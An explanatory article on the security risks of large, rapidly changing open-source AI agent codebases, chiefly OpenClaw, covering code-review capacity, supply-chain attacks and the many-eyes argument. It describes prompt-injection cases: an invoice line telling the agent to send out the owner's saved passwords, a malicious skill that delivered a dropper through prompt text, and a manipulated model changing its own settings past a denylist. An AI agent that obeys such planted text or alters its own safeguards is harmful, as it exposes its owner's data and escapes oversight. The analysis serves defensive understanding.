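# Security risks of large, under-reviewed open-source AI agent codebases

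## Agent software, code review and the software supply chain

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and software carries them out. A personal agent does this on its owner's computer, with access to the owner's files, passwords and chat accounts. Many personal agents are open source, so anyone may read the code, copy it and propose changes. People have long cited this openness as a reason to trust a program, arguing that someone will find any mistakes or malicious code in it.

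Making source code public improves security only if someone reviews it. Some agent projects have grown to hundreds of thousands of lines of code within months, and critics argue that nobody can review that much. Assessing their argument requires understanding how agents work, how people write and review open-source code, and how attackers compromise it.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the most prominent of these agents, began as a convenience for its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. In a 2026 talk that the newsletter The AI Corner wrote up, he recalled stepping away from some running coding agents one night in November 2025, with no good way to check on them from his phone. An hour later, a model had built him a relay between WhatsApp and his Mac. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) dates the project's first commit (a recorded change to the code) to 25 November.

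Steinberger first called the assistant Clawd, or Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. After Anthropic's lawyers objected, he renamed it Moltbot in January 2026, and then OpenClaw. He wrote in OpenClaw's announcement that he had done a trademark search before adopting that name. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) dates the change to OpenClaw to 29 January. (An agent framework is software for building or running AI agents.) In February Steinberger joined OpenAI, and the project moved to a non-profit foundation.

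O'Reilly recounts that early users texted the agent on Telegram or WhatsApp, and it managed their calendars, sorted their email, ran scripts and browsed the web. By late August 2026, OpenClaw's README, the introductory page of its code repository, also listed Slack, Discord, Google Chat, Signal and iMessage. By then, companion apps also let the agent use a device's camera and screen. Each connection adds to the attack surface, the points where an attacker can supply input to a system or influence it.

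*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) called OpenClaw the hottest project in AI on 30 January, when the project had over 114,000 stars on GitHub, which hosts its code. A star is a user's bookmark or mark of approval, and a fork is a user's own copy of the repository. The later figures below come from GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) and from two tracking services, Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) and Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026).

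| Date in 2026 | Stars | Forks | Commits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | over 114,000 | – | – | Willison |
| 15 February | 196,000 | – | 10,000 | Willison |
| 19 May | 372,800 | 77,300 | – | Star History |
| 26 August | about 388,000 | 81,000 | more than 80,000 | GitHub |
| 15 November | 394,500 | 87,800 | – | Trendshift |

The project's stars levelled off after May, but changes to its code continued at a high rate. Between mid-February and late August it took in some 70,000 commits, around 365 a day. In the 61 days to 15 November, Trendshift counted 31,660 merged pull requests, more than 500 a day, with a peak of 992 on 16 October. Many of these changes may be only a line or two long, so the counts better indicate how often someone should have been reviewing code than how much code there is. Steinberger also said in his talk that the program had at one point reached about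 9,500 configuration options, and that no amount of testing could cover all their combinations. In September, InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported a major new version with changes including installation, memory, add-ons and security.

The developer Gavriel Cohen published NanoClaw, a much smaller personal agent, in early 2026 in reaction to OpenClaw. Cohen kept its core short enough for one person to read, and it runs agents inside containers, where the operating system lets a program see only the files and services it is given.

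### From a chat message to a command

Suppose the owner of a laptop messages OpenClaw on Telegram from a train, asking it to find the electrician's invoice in the downloads folder, move it to the tax folder and report the total. Suwansathit and colleagues trace the path of such a message through the source code as of April 2026, and OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation gives the same broad sequence.

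The message first reaches a channel adapter, the code that handles Telegram. The adapter checks the sender against the owner's list of allowed senders, identifies the message's conversation, and passes the message to the Gateway, a server process that routes messages and authenticates whatever connects to it. By default, the Gateway listens only on the computer's own internal address, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. It processes the messages in each conversation one at a time.

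Next, the software builds a prompt, the full text that the model will receive. The prompt includes OpenClaw's standing instructions, some background files, the earlier conversation, the new message and any skills. A skill is an add-on made of written instructions and often code; users can write their own, have the agent write one, or download other people's from a public registry called ClawHub, as All Things Open describes. OpenClaw gives the instructions in an installed skill the same level of trust as the owner's own.

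The model answers with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, in this case a shell command that searches the downloads folder. The call is only text, and nothing happens on the laptop until other code acts on it. OpenClaw handles simple calls, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, within its own process. It sends a shell command back through the Gateway to a separate program on the user's machine, which checks the command against a list of permitted ones and looks up whether the owner has approved it before running it. If the owner has turned on sandboxing, the command runs inside a container. Otherwise it runs directly on the machine, with access to everything the owner can open.

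In the owner's main conversation, tools run on the host unless the owner configures a sandbox. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the default settings also allow host commands to run without approval. The maintainers describe this as a deliberate choice for a program with one trusted user. Each tool's output goes back to the model, which makes further tool calls until it has a reply for the owner. By default, one run can last up to 48 hours. The agent can also start without a message. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes it as staying on in the background and waking at intervals while its owner sleeps.

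But the invoice came from someone else. If it contains a line telling the reader to send the owner's saved passwords to some address, that line enters the prompt along with the owner's request, and the model may follow it. Planting text where a model will read it, so that the model follows an attacker's instructions, is called prompt injection. When Steinberger announced the OpenClaw name, he called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry. That same week, Willison thought it made OpenClaw the project most likely to end in a "Challenger disaster". The project's own advice is to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage a manipulated model can do, which is the job of the code around the model.

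### Why an ordinary bug is more serious here

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, use the term "agent runtime" for the code between the model and the machine. This code builds prompts, interprets the model's output, dispatches tools, loads skills, writes to memory and checks permissions. The researchers argue that an agent can be unsafe even if each component around the runtime is sound. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request, but the code that parses its answer may drop the refusal. A sandbox may work correctly, but the dispatcher may resolve a file path to somewhere outside it. The skill loader may also run a skill's setup code before checking permissions.

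Programmers have been making mistakes like these for decades, but Zhang and colleagues find that the code's authority is different here. Every stage of the runtime has the full rights of the user who started the agent, and no internal boundary separates the stages. A missing check at any stage can therefore let a stranger's input reach the shell, the files and the stored passwords.

By default, an agent has its user's full rights, as a text editor does, and is exposed to strangers' content almost as much as a web browser. A text editor can delete its user's files, but strangers cannot send it messages. Browser makers run the code of web pages in separate processes with few rights because browsers load strangers' content all day. OpenClaw reduces the agent's exposure by requiring the owner, on most channels, to approve a pairing code before an unknown sender can start chatting. That check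 does not cover the emails, documents and web pages that the agent opens on the owner's behalf.

An incomplete list of protected settings can be a serious flaw in an AI agent but would matter little in a calendar program. An entry in OSV (2026), a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes such a case in OpenClaw, which allows its agent to change some of its own settings. The code used a denylist, a list of settings the agent must not change, so any setting the developers forgot to list was unprotected. In version 2026.4.23 they replaced it with a list of the few settings the agent may change. They rated the flaw as high in severity, even though only the owner could reach the feature, because the language model is not trusted under OpenClaw's security model. A hostile email could, in principle, cause the model to change a setting that the denylist had missed.

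### How people check and deliver open code

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by opening a pull request, which shows the lines to add and remove. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept changes or publish releases, then merges or rejects it. Before that decision, the change should go through code review, in which someone other than the author checks it for errors and, where security is at stake, considers what a hostile user could do with it. A project's review burden is the effort needed to review its existing code and each later change well enough to judge the program's security. The number of pull requests alone makes OpenClaw's burden heavy. One maintainer told GitHub that some contributors had several hundred open at once, generated by automated systems that searched the project for issues.

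Besides the project's own code, an agent usually also runs dependencies, which are pieces of outside code it needs for jobs such as parsing a file format or connecting to a chat service. Developers choose the direct dependencies, while transitive dependencies are included because other dependencies need them. Both kinds usually come from a package registry, a public service that hosts packaged code for download, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python.

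OpenClaw also reaches many of its users through npm. The install command in its README fetches the newest release, so two people who run it a week apart may get different code. Users can instead pin the package, which means fixing the exact version so that npm does not install new releases automatically. Either way, they install a package that somebody built and uploaded. The package is normally built from the source files that reviewers see on GitHub, but downloading it does not prove that the two match.

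When someone finds a flaw, the project can publish a security advisory, a notice about that one flaw that usually lists its severity and the affected versions. Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 OpenClaw advisories from the ten and a half weeks to 15 April 2026. Each project's rules determine what qualifies for an advisory. OpenClaw's maintainers take no action on a report of prompt injection unless the attack also bypasses a policy, a login check or a sandbox, so a count of advisories leaves out many cases in which, as they put it, "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

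### Accidental flaws and inserted code

Dangerous code can get into a program by mistake or on purpose. The incomplete denylist was a mistake. Its developers meant to protect the settings but left a gap, which nobody could fix or exploit until someone noticed it. To exploit an accidental flaw, an attacker has to discover it and then get the right input to it. An honest researcher may find the flaw first, and a user who installs the developers' fix before an attacker exploits it has lost nothing.

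An attacker who inserts malicious code knows from the start what it does and has every reason to disguise it. The code can act as soon as the victim installs or runs the software, and removing it later does not undo the theft of any passwords it has copied. An attack that reaches its victims through software they trust is called a supply-chain attack, and the malicious code may arrive in a package, an update, a build tool or an add-on. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that delivered a two-stage dropper, a program that brings in further malware, through the text in the model's prompt, so it never triggered OpenClaw's checks on shell commands.

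Careful review of the repository helps catch mistakes, but it is less effective against an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's publishing password, because that attacker can upload a package containing code that was never in the repository. The usual precautions can also conflict. Users who install every update immediately get fixes for known flaws soonest, but they are also among the first to receive a malicious release. Pinning an old version avoids the malicious release but leaves the known flaws unfixed.

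Malicious changes and honest mistakes can be hard to tell apart in practice. A malicious contributor can leave out a permission check and let the omission pass for an oversight. An honest mistake in the skill loader can also give a malicious skill more power than the skill's author expected.

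## The argument that code too large to read cannot be trusted

Gavriel Cohen, the developer of NanoClaw, made the case against OpenClaw's size in one passage of a blog post about containers. On 28 February Cohen (2026), in *Don't trust AI agents*, wrote that a program of nearly half a million lines "breaks the basic premise of open source security." The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

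1. Open-source code earns trust because people other than its authors can read it and report its flaws.
2. This works only if people really do read it, and most projects stay small enough for that.
3. A very large project can earn trust another way, through an organisation with an established review process. Google does this for Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, which has over 35 million lines.
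4. OpenClaw's developers wrote about 400,000 lines in weeks, without a proper review process, and nobody has reviewed them.
5. Vulnerabilities hide in complex code, and the parts of OpenClaw that an owner never uses are still loaded and still open to attack.
6. So the openness of OpenClaw's code gives its users no good reason to trust it.

Under premise 3, a large program can still be trustworthy, so the conclusion depends on the missing review process at least as much as on the headline figure of 400,000 lines.

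The argument also combines three claims about size that need different evidence. The first is that more code contains more flaws. The second is that each line gets less review as the code grows, which is true only if reviewers' time doesn't grow as fast. The third is that attackers can still reach unused code, which depends on how the program loads its parts.

Cohen has a stake in the argument, since the post recommends NanoClaw as the alternative. According to VentureBeat, he and his brother also founded Qwibit, a marketing agency that runs its sales pipeline on NanoClaw, and both hold senior positions at a public relations firm. These interests are a reason to check the figures, though they don't affect whether the argument is valid.

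Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) does not support Cohen's claim that Microsoft had confirmed the point about complexity. Cohen's reason was that OpenClaw's risks could emerge through normal API calls (requests from one program to another) when no one person could see the full picture. Microsoft's post doesn't mention the size of the code or how many people have read it. It mentions APIs in the fourth step of an imagined attack, after a malicious skill has stolen the owner's access tokens. The attacker then uses the tokens through standard interfaces, where the activity looks like ordinary automation. Cohen's wording is closer to TechRadar's news story about the post, *Microsoft says OpenClaw is "not appropriate to run..."*, which includes the phrase "normal API calls" but doesn't mention code size either.

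Microsoft attributed the risk to combining untrusted code and untrusted instructions in one program that holds valid credentials. A 3,000-line agent with the same access would have the same problem. Microsoft's advice to run OpenClaw only on a separate or virtual machine does support the rest of Cohen's post, which is about containment.

### How large OpenClaw is

Published counts of OpenClaw's code differ by a factor of more than two. The counts below include one from the README of nanobot, another small rival, and one from *OpenClaw Scores a C. The Most-Starred Project on GitHub Has Real Problems* (2026) by Octokraft, which sells code-analysis software. The latest is from *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven agents.

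| Date in 2026 | Size | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | over 430,000 lines | – | nanobot |
| 28 February | about 400,000 lines | – | Cohen |
| 15 March | 1.1 million lines | code and tests | Octokraft |
| 5 June | 16,433 files | JavaScript and TypeScript files | Zhang and colleagues |
| July | over 500,000 lines | primary source tree | Barbaste and colleagues |

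Most of the gap is tests, which developers run to check that the program works and users never run. Octokraft counted 480,598 lines of tests, which leaves roughly 620,000 lines for everything else. The date of a count also matters, because Octokraft found that the project had added 315,000 lines of tests in about eight weeks, after researchers disclosed a series of security flaws. Reviewers can mostly skip the tests when looking for honest mistakes, but not when looking for malicious code, since test files are a good place to hide it.

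The line count also depends on whether it includes generated code, which a tool writes from a specification, and vendored code, which developers copy in from another project. Generated code is usually a small part of the total. In *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of 4,225 company repositories, it makes up 3.3% of all lines, and the median repository has none. Blank lines and comments affect the total more. The median repository in that dataset has 14,157 raw lines but only 10,384 logical lines, which normally exclude blanks and comments.

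The July figure is the best recent one, because it comes from a fixed release, version 2026.6.11, and from researchers with no competing agent to sell. Barbaste and colleagues counted the lines in the primary source tree (the main directory of program code) and put OpenClaw in the range of about 500,000 to 600,000 lines. They warn that such counts are approximate and depend on the counting convention. OpenClaw has since had a major new version and tens of thousands of further changes, so half a million lines may now be too low.

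Half a million lines is large but not extraordinary. In the *CIDR* dataset, 7.6% of the company repositories are larger. OpenClaw is more unusual for having reached this size in well under a year.

Comparisons with small rivals need more care than the counts themselves, because the counts can cover different parts of a program. Nanobot advertises "~4,000 lines" and gives 430,000 for OpenClaw, but the script behind the first number counts only Nanobot's core agent code, while the OpenClaw figure isn't limited to core code. VentureBeat's article put NanoClaw's core at about 500 lines, and Cohen's post put the whole program at about 3,000. Even in neutral research, Barbaste and colleagues describe Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program, as a 100-line agent and elsewhere put its source tree at around 5,000 lines.

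### How long it would take to read

Researchers have measured how fast people can review code effectively. The figures programmers quote most often come from a study of code reviews at Cisco, conducted by SmartBear, a company that sells review software. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, reported that Cisco's engineers got their best results at about 300 lines an hour or slower, and that their effectiveness fell sharply after about an hour. CMCrossroads gives the study's upper limits as 500 lines an hour and 400 lines in one review.

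These numbers are rules of thumb. Reviewers in the Cisco study worked at very different speeds, even on the same code. The blogger Mike Conley was bothered by the finding that reviewers caught defects at a steady hourly rate whatever the circumstances, since one would expect the rate to depend on code quality and the reader's experience. If the rate is steady for an hour and then falls, long reviews will show fewer defects per line simply because the reader is tired.

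*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) gives firmer evidence for reading slowly. It analyses two sets of programs, 371 and 246, written by developers trained to log their own time and defects. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after the researchers adjusted for the developers' ability. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects. A reviewer may therefore miss almost half even at this recommended pace, and these developers were checking short programs they had written themselves.

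The hours below are simply the number of lines divided by the reading rate, for one reader going through the code once.

| Code | Lines | At 200 an hour | At 300 an hour | At 500 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoClaw, by Cohen's count | 3,000 | 15 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| OpenClaw, by Cohen's count | 400,000 | 2,000 hours | 1,333 hours | 800 hours |
| OpenClaw's primary source tree, July | 500,000 | 2,500 hours | 1,667 hours | 1,000 hours |
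| OpenClaw with tests, March | 1,100,000 | 5,500 hours | 3,667 hours | 2,200 hours |

Few people can read code attentively for eight hours a day. Someone who read 300 lines an hour for four hours a day, 220 days a year, would need almost two years to read the July source tree. These studies measured the search for defects of every kind. A security review would probably be slower, because the reader has to follow hostile input from file to file.

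By the same arithmetic, a careful review of NanoClaw would take longer than has been claimed. Cohen wrote that a competent developer could review all of it in an afternoon, but reading 3,000 lines in four hours means reading 750 an hour, two and a half times the rate that worked best at Cisco. VentureBeat's article said that a person or an AI could audit the 500-line core in about eight minutes, or 3,750 lines an hour. An afternoon is enough to learn how NanoClaw fits together. Three colleagues could also read the code carefully in that time if they split it up, though each would know only a third of it. One careful reader would need two or three days. A user might still take that on, but it would cover only NanoClaw's own code, which relies on a software kit from Anthropic for much of its work.

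However, ten reviewers working four hours a day could complete the 1,667 hours of review in about 42 working days, and companies pay for security audits on that scale. Cohen told VentureBeat that with half a million lines "nobody's reviewing that", which is a fair guess about users and volunteers. But a full review is possible, provided the code doesn't change in the meantime.

### Code that keeps changing

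OpenClaw's code changes quickly. It had 80,000 commits by late August, or about 290 a day since the project began. In the *CIDR* dataset, nine out of ten company repositories have 809 commits or fewer in their whole recorded history, a number OpenClaw passes every three days on average.

If the ten reviewers had started in mid-September, they would have finished in mid-November. By then, according to Trendshift, the project had merged more than 31,000 further pull requests, so their report would have described a version that nobody was installing any more.

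They could read only the changes instead of starting again, but even that is a lot of work. No one has published the typical size of a merged change at OpenClaw, so this estimate uses a low figure from other projects. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) found that half of the low-quality submissions in its sample changed 37 lines or fewer. At 37 lines each, OpenClaw's 500 or so merged pull requests a day would add up to about 19,000 changed lines. Reading them at 300 lines an hour would take more than 60 hours, or the whole daily effort of some 16 careful readers, weekends included.

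Reviewers who read only the changes also miss some flaws. For example, a function might open any requested file, and a reviewer might approve it because the only code that calls it checks the file's location first. A month later, another contributor calls the function elsewhere and leaves out the check. The function has not changed, so the pull request shows only one harmless-looking line, and a reviewer has to remember or look up what the function does to see the danger. Reviewers will remember less often as the program changes faster and more people contribute to it.

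Pinning one reviewed version offers a user little escape when the program has hundreds of published flaws.

### The flood of pull requests

Maintainers also spend time on changes they never accept. Bathija (2026) reported in *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* that OpenClaw received two pull requests a week in December 2025 and 3,400 a week by February. Bathija works at Greptile, which sells AI review of pull requests and whose users include OpenClaw. The company gains if human review looks hopeless, but it can also see the pull request traffic directly.

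Maintainers merged about 48% of pull requests before the surge and under 9.3% after it. One person submitted 106 in a day, with a median gap of three seconds between them. Many contributors duplicated each other's work. More than ten people tried to add the same search engine, and six separately fixed one bug in how the agent handled language settings for web searches. At only five minutes each, 3,400 submissions a week would take 283 hours to review, which is full-time work for seven people, not counting the time needed to study promising changes in depth.

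Those maintainers did seem to be selective. They merged 18.6% of pull requests from contributors who had submitted more than five, against 8.2% from newcomers. They also merged 35% of refactors, which reorganise existing code without changing what it does, compared with 9% of new features. Bathija takes this to mean that surviving changes require a real understanding of the code. Maintainers may also find refactors easier to accept because they add nothing new for users to complain about.

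Between September and November, OpenClaw merged over 500 pull requests a day, slightly more than people had been submitting each day in February. The project had gained maintainers and begun to use AI reviewers, so it may have had the capacity to check them all, but the counts are also consistent with it checking each one less.

Few other projects have had anything like this. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. They found 1,786 in just 76 repositories, and two of those repositories accounted for over 40% of the total. The monthly number climbed from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May and stayed near that level through July. These figures certainly undercount the problem, because most maintainers who close a bad submission do not label it. Still, they suggest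 that slop is concentrated in a small number of well-known projects.

GitHub has responded by limiting how many pull requests one contributor can have open in a repository. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* acknowledges that this does not stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of repositories at once. The limit also does not help a project with thousands of contributors who send one or two each.

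### Whether size and change predict vulnerabilities

If the number of defects per thousand lines of code stays about the same, a program with 100 times the code has about 100 times the defects. CMCrossroads says mature code typically has 20 to 30 defects per thousand lines and new code at least 50, but adds that such rules are easily overturned. Most defects don't affect security, so researchers have looked at vulnerabilities directly.

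The best-known study, by Yonghee Shin and colleagues in 2011, examined the Firefox browser and Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel. For every source file, they computed 28 measures of how complex the code was, how much it had changed (its "churn"), and how many developers had worked on it and in what pattern. They then compared the files with known vulnerabilities to the rest. At least 24 of the 28 measures separated the two groups in both projects. *Vulnerability Prediction Based on Weighted Software Network for Secure Software Building* (2019) reports that the study's model using all three kinds of measure identified over 80% of the known vulnerable files, with false positives below 25%.

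A model with those error rates is less useful to a reviewer than it sounds. In a program with 10,000 files, 300 of which contain a vulnerability, it would flag about 240 of the vulnerable files and as many as 2,400 of the clean ones, so as few as one flagged file in eleven would contain a vulnerability. Shin's team estimated that the model would let inspectors read 71% fewer files than if they picked files at random, but only 28% fewer lines, because the flagged files were long.

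This supports Cohen's argument with good evidence that more code and more change go with more vulnerabilities. It does not show that a line in a large program is more likely to contain a flaw than a line in a small one, but the argument does not depend on this, because an attacker may need only one flaw. However, the study compared files within a project, so the same relationship may not hold between projects. People may also find more vulnerabilities in large, frequently changed files partly because they look there more.

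Later researchers still measure size and change, but they have added many others. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (2026) uses 43 measures. Length is one of the 22 that describe the code itself, along with the number of paths through it. The other 21 cover the code's history, including churn, the number of authors and their experience.

OpenClaw's own record offers a weaker hint. Octokraft found that in the eight weeks when the maintainers were rushing out security fixes, the number of "code smells", patterns that tend to make code hard to maintain, tripled, and inconsistencies in style and structure quadrupled. Octokraft concluded that the code had become both more secure and messier. But the codebase was also growing quickly over those weeks, so part of the increase must come from the added code.

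### Code that an owner never uses

Cohen's claim about unused code is the hardest of the three to judge. OpenClaw supports more than 20 chat services, but a typical owner connects it to only one or two. Cohen wrote that the code for the others is still loaded, remains part of the attack surface and is "still reachable by prompt injections and rogue agents."

Code may sit unused on the disk, be loaded into memory, or be active and accepting input. If an owner has never set up Slack, a stranger cannot send the agent a Slack message, and so cannot exploit a bug in the code that reads Slack messages. In most ordinary software, such a bug would then not be a concern.

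An agent adds a complication because it can change its own settings. OpenClaw's incomplete denylist, for example, let a manipulated model change some of them. If one of those settings turned on a dormant feature, the attacker could then exploit a flaw in that feature. OpenClaw had thousands of configuration options, so there were many features to turn on.

Dormant code matters less when the agent can already run any command on the machine, as OpenClaw's can by default. An attacker who controls such an agent doesn't need to activate a faulty Slack connector, because the shell already gives access to everything the connector would. Dormant code is more dangerous when the owner has restricted the agent by turning on the sandbox and limiting its tools, because an attacker may then use that code to get around the restrictions.

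According to Octokraft's analysis in March, OpenClaw's plug-ins ran inside the same process as the Gateway, with access to its shared data, and a plug-in the owner switched off stayed in memory until the whole program restarted. This supports Cohen's point about features that somebody has tried and abandoned, but it is weaker support for the idea that everything in the repository is always loaded.

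### Lines of code as a measure

Programmers have mocked lines of code as a measure for decades, mostly because managers have used it to judge productivity, even though a programmer who replaces 500 lines with 50 has usually improved the program. Reformatting a file can also change its length without changing what it does, and ten dense lines may take longer to understand than a hundred plain ones.

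The objection is much weaker when applied to how long a program takes to read. The inspection studies measured reading speed in lines, and the speeds varied a good deal, but no plausible variation would offset the more than hundredfold difference between NanoClaw and OpenClaw.

Line count is a poor measure of safety because some of the extra lines make a program safer. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the code in large agents handles things other than the task itself, including security, error recovery and the user interface. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has about 1.1 million lines, including sandboxes for three operating systems and rules for which commands may run. Mini-SWE-Agent is shorter, but its own safety code only limits cost and the number of steps, so judging the two by length would favor the one with hardly any built-in protection.

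The amount of code a reviewer has to trust would be a better measure than total length. Suppose a program of 500,000 lines sends every risky action through 5,000 lines of permission checks, and the operating system prevents the rest of the code from bypassing them. A reviewer could then concentrate on those 5,000 lines, which would take about 17 hours. A program of 50,000 lines in which any part can do anything would take ten times as long to review. In this respect, OpenClaw's structure is a greater problem than its length. Its runtime has no internal boundaries, as Zhang and colleagues found, so a reviewer has little basis for leaving anything out. Cohen similarly complains that an owner cannot even define which code is theirs.

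### The case of Chromium

Chromium is a counterexample to the idea that people can trust only code they can read. Billions of people use browsers built on it, though nobody has read all of its 35 million lines. At 300 lines an hour, four hours a day, reading them would take one person about 130 years.

Cohen answers that people trust Google's review process. That is reasonable, but it concedes much of the argument, because trusting a review process does not require reading the whole codebase. Chromium's developers review each change before it goes in, so they read the code in small pieces over many years, and the work grows with the number of changes. The browser also runs in separate processes, which reduces the damage from a mistake that reviewers miss.

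Google's way of working is not unusual. Cohen wrote that most open-source projects stay small enough for many people to read, which may be true of the typical project. But the programs that the world depends on are often big, and *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* notes that most large, successful open-source projects have adopted peer review as one of their main methods of quality control. Even Cohen, when he described to VentureBeat how developers vet a piece of outside code, mentioned its stars, its maintainers and whether it has a proper process, but not reading the code.

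So the question about OpenClaw is whether a competent person examines each change, and Cohen's premise on this point is out of date. In February he wrote that the project had no proper review process. By the time GitHub interviewed the maintainers, about six months into the project, they were asking contributors for screenshots, test results and transcripts of their conversations with coding agents, and often corrected submissions themselves before merging them. Steinberger said the team cared less about who wrote the code than about whether the contributor had thought the feature through.

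The project does have a review process, but it is young and handles far more changes per maintainer than most. It also covers only code added since it began, not the several hundred thousand lines written in the project's first weeks. Outsiders have reviewed parts of that early code, and the 602 security advisories that Zhang and colleagues counted between 31 January and 15 May show that some of them read closely. Close reading does not necessarily make the code secure, since reviewers miss vulnerabilities even in Chromium.

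## Whether many readers make open code secure

Cohen's first premise rests on the many-eyes argument, which holds that open code becomes secure because many people can read it. People who make this argument usually quote the programmer Eric Raymond: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Raymond was explaining how Linux's developers fixed ordinary bugs so quickly, though people now quote him mostly in arguments about security.

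### What Raymond claimed

Raymond also gave a more careful version in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999). With enough testers and co-developers, he wrote, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone." Around 1991, Torvalds sometimes released a new kernel more than once a day. Users ran each release in their own ways and reported the problems they hit. Raymond argued that more users find more bugs because each one stresses the program differently, without having to coordinate with the others.

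Torvalds objected to Raymond's original wording. He said that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is harder.

Vulnerabilities are even harder to find than ordinary bugs. When an ordinary bug crashes a program or makes it print the wrong total, users complain. A vulnerability usually causes no trouble until someone sends input that no normal user would send, such as a 60,000-character password. Widespread use is therefore a good way to expose ordinary bugs, but most vulnerabilities are found only when someone looks for them.

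Data from Chromium supports this distinction. Felivel Camilo, Andrew Meneely and Meiyappan Nagappan compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities across five releases of the browser (2015 abstract, in the Rochester Institute of Technology software engineering department's *Publications* list). A file's bugs before release were only weakly linked to its vulnerabilities afterwards, and the files with the highest density of bugs were not the ones with the highest density of vulnerabilities. Users who report every bug they meet could therefore still miss the most vulnerable files.

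Others made the stronger claim about security. A paper that the Linux company Red Hat commissioned from the security firm TruSecure stated that the security benefits of open source "stem directly from its openness". Microsoft's blog post *Linus's Law aka "Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow"* (2006) cited that paper as an example of how people used the law. Microsoft was then selling closed-source rivals to Linux, but its blogger accepted Raymond's own statement and pointed out that nothing in it is limited to open source. The blogger also noticed an unstated assumption that changes to the code don't create new problems faster than people solve the old ones. OpenClaw may change too fast to meet that condition.

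Raymond's original claim does fit OpenClaw, where six people separately fixed the same bug in web searches.

### A model of readers and flaws

A little arithmetic shows what the security claim requires. Suppose a program contains one flaw, and each of n people reads a randomly chosen share c of the code. Anyone who reads the faulty passage notices the flaw with probability p. One reader then finds it with probability cp and misses it with probability 1 − cp. If the readers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

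(1 − cp)^n

The table gives this chance of survival for three values of p.

| Readers | Share each one reads | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | all of it | 60% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 61% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured c or p for OpenClaw, and p must differ greatly between a password visible in the code and a subtle error in the order of two operations.

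A thousand people who each read 1% do almost as well as ten who read everything, because both groups add up to ten readings of the whole program. When cp is small, the chance of survival is close to e^(−ncp), so for a given p it depends only on nc, the total amount of reading. If a program grows tenfold and people spend no more time on it, nc falls to a tenth. One percent of OpenClaw's half a million lines is 5,000 lines, which take about 17 hours to read carefully. To match the bottom row of the table, OpenClaw would need a thousand volunteers who each spend that long reading. It has far more than a thousand users, but those who install or star it without opening a source file add nothing to nc.

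Real programs also have more than one flaw. If a program has 100 flaws, and the chance p that one complete reading finds a given flaw is 0.2, ten readings leave about 11 flaws in place. Reducing the expected number below one takes 21 readings.

### Readers who look in the same places

The model overestimates the chance of finding a flaw, because real readers don't choose files at random. They are likely to open the code for a feature they use, or a file that a recent report has drawn attention to. If all thousand readers picked the same 1% of the program, a flaw anywhere else would survive, and adding more readers of that 1% wouldn't help. The overall chance of a flaw surviving would be about 99%, instead of 13.5%.

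Readers can also share blind spots. A p of 0.2 could mean that every reader has a one-in-five chance of finding each flaw, or that every reader finds the same fifth of the flaws and misses the rest. In the second case, the first reader finds everything that anyone will ever find, and a flaw's chance of survival stays at 80% even after ten thousand more people read the code. Most code presumably falls somewhere in between, but any variation in how easy flaws are to spot means that an extra reader helps less than the formula suggests.

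Raymond attributed Linux's success partly to its co-developers' different analytical tools and ways of seeing a problem. A second reader who knows cryptography may be more useful than a hundred with the same training as the first.

### How many reviewers help

The software engineer Robert Glass listed Linus's law as a fallacy in his book *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*. He found no evidence for it and cited research in which the number of bugs found does not rise in proportion to the number of reviewers. He put the useful maximum at two to four reviewers and said that any more find much less. Glass did not say that open source was better or worse than closed source, as Adam Petersen emphasised in a review of the book.

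A controlled experiment at Lucent Technologies, which made telephone equipment, supports the same conclusion. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) studied 88 inspections of a compiler that professional developers were writing. They randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each inspection from a pool of 11 experienced developers, and had a separate team inspect some of the code a second time. Neither the number of reviewers nor the second inspection made a significant difference to how many defects the reviewers found, though some arrangements took far longer. CIO's *Rethinking software development, testing and inspection* concluded that teams of more than two were not worth having.

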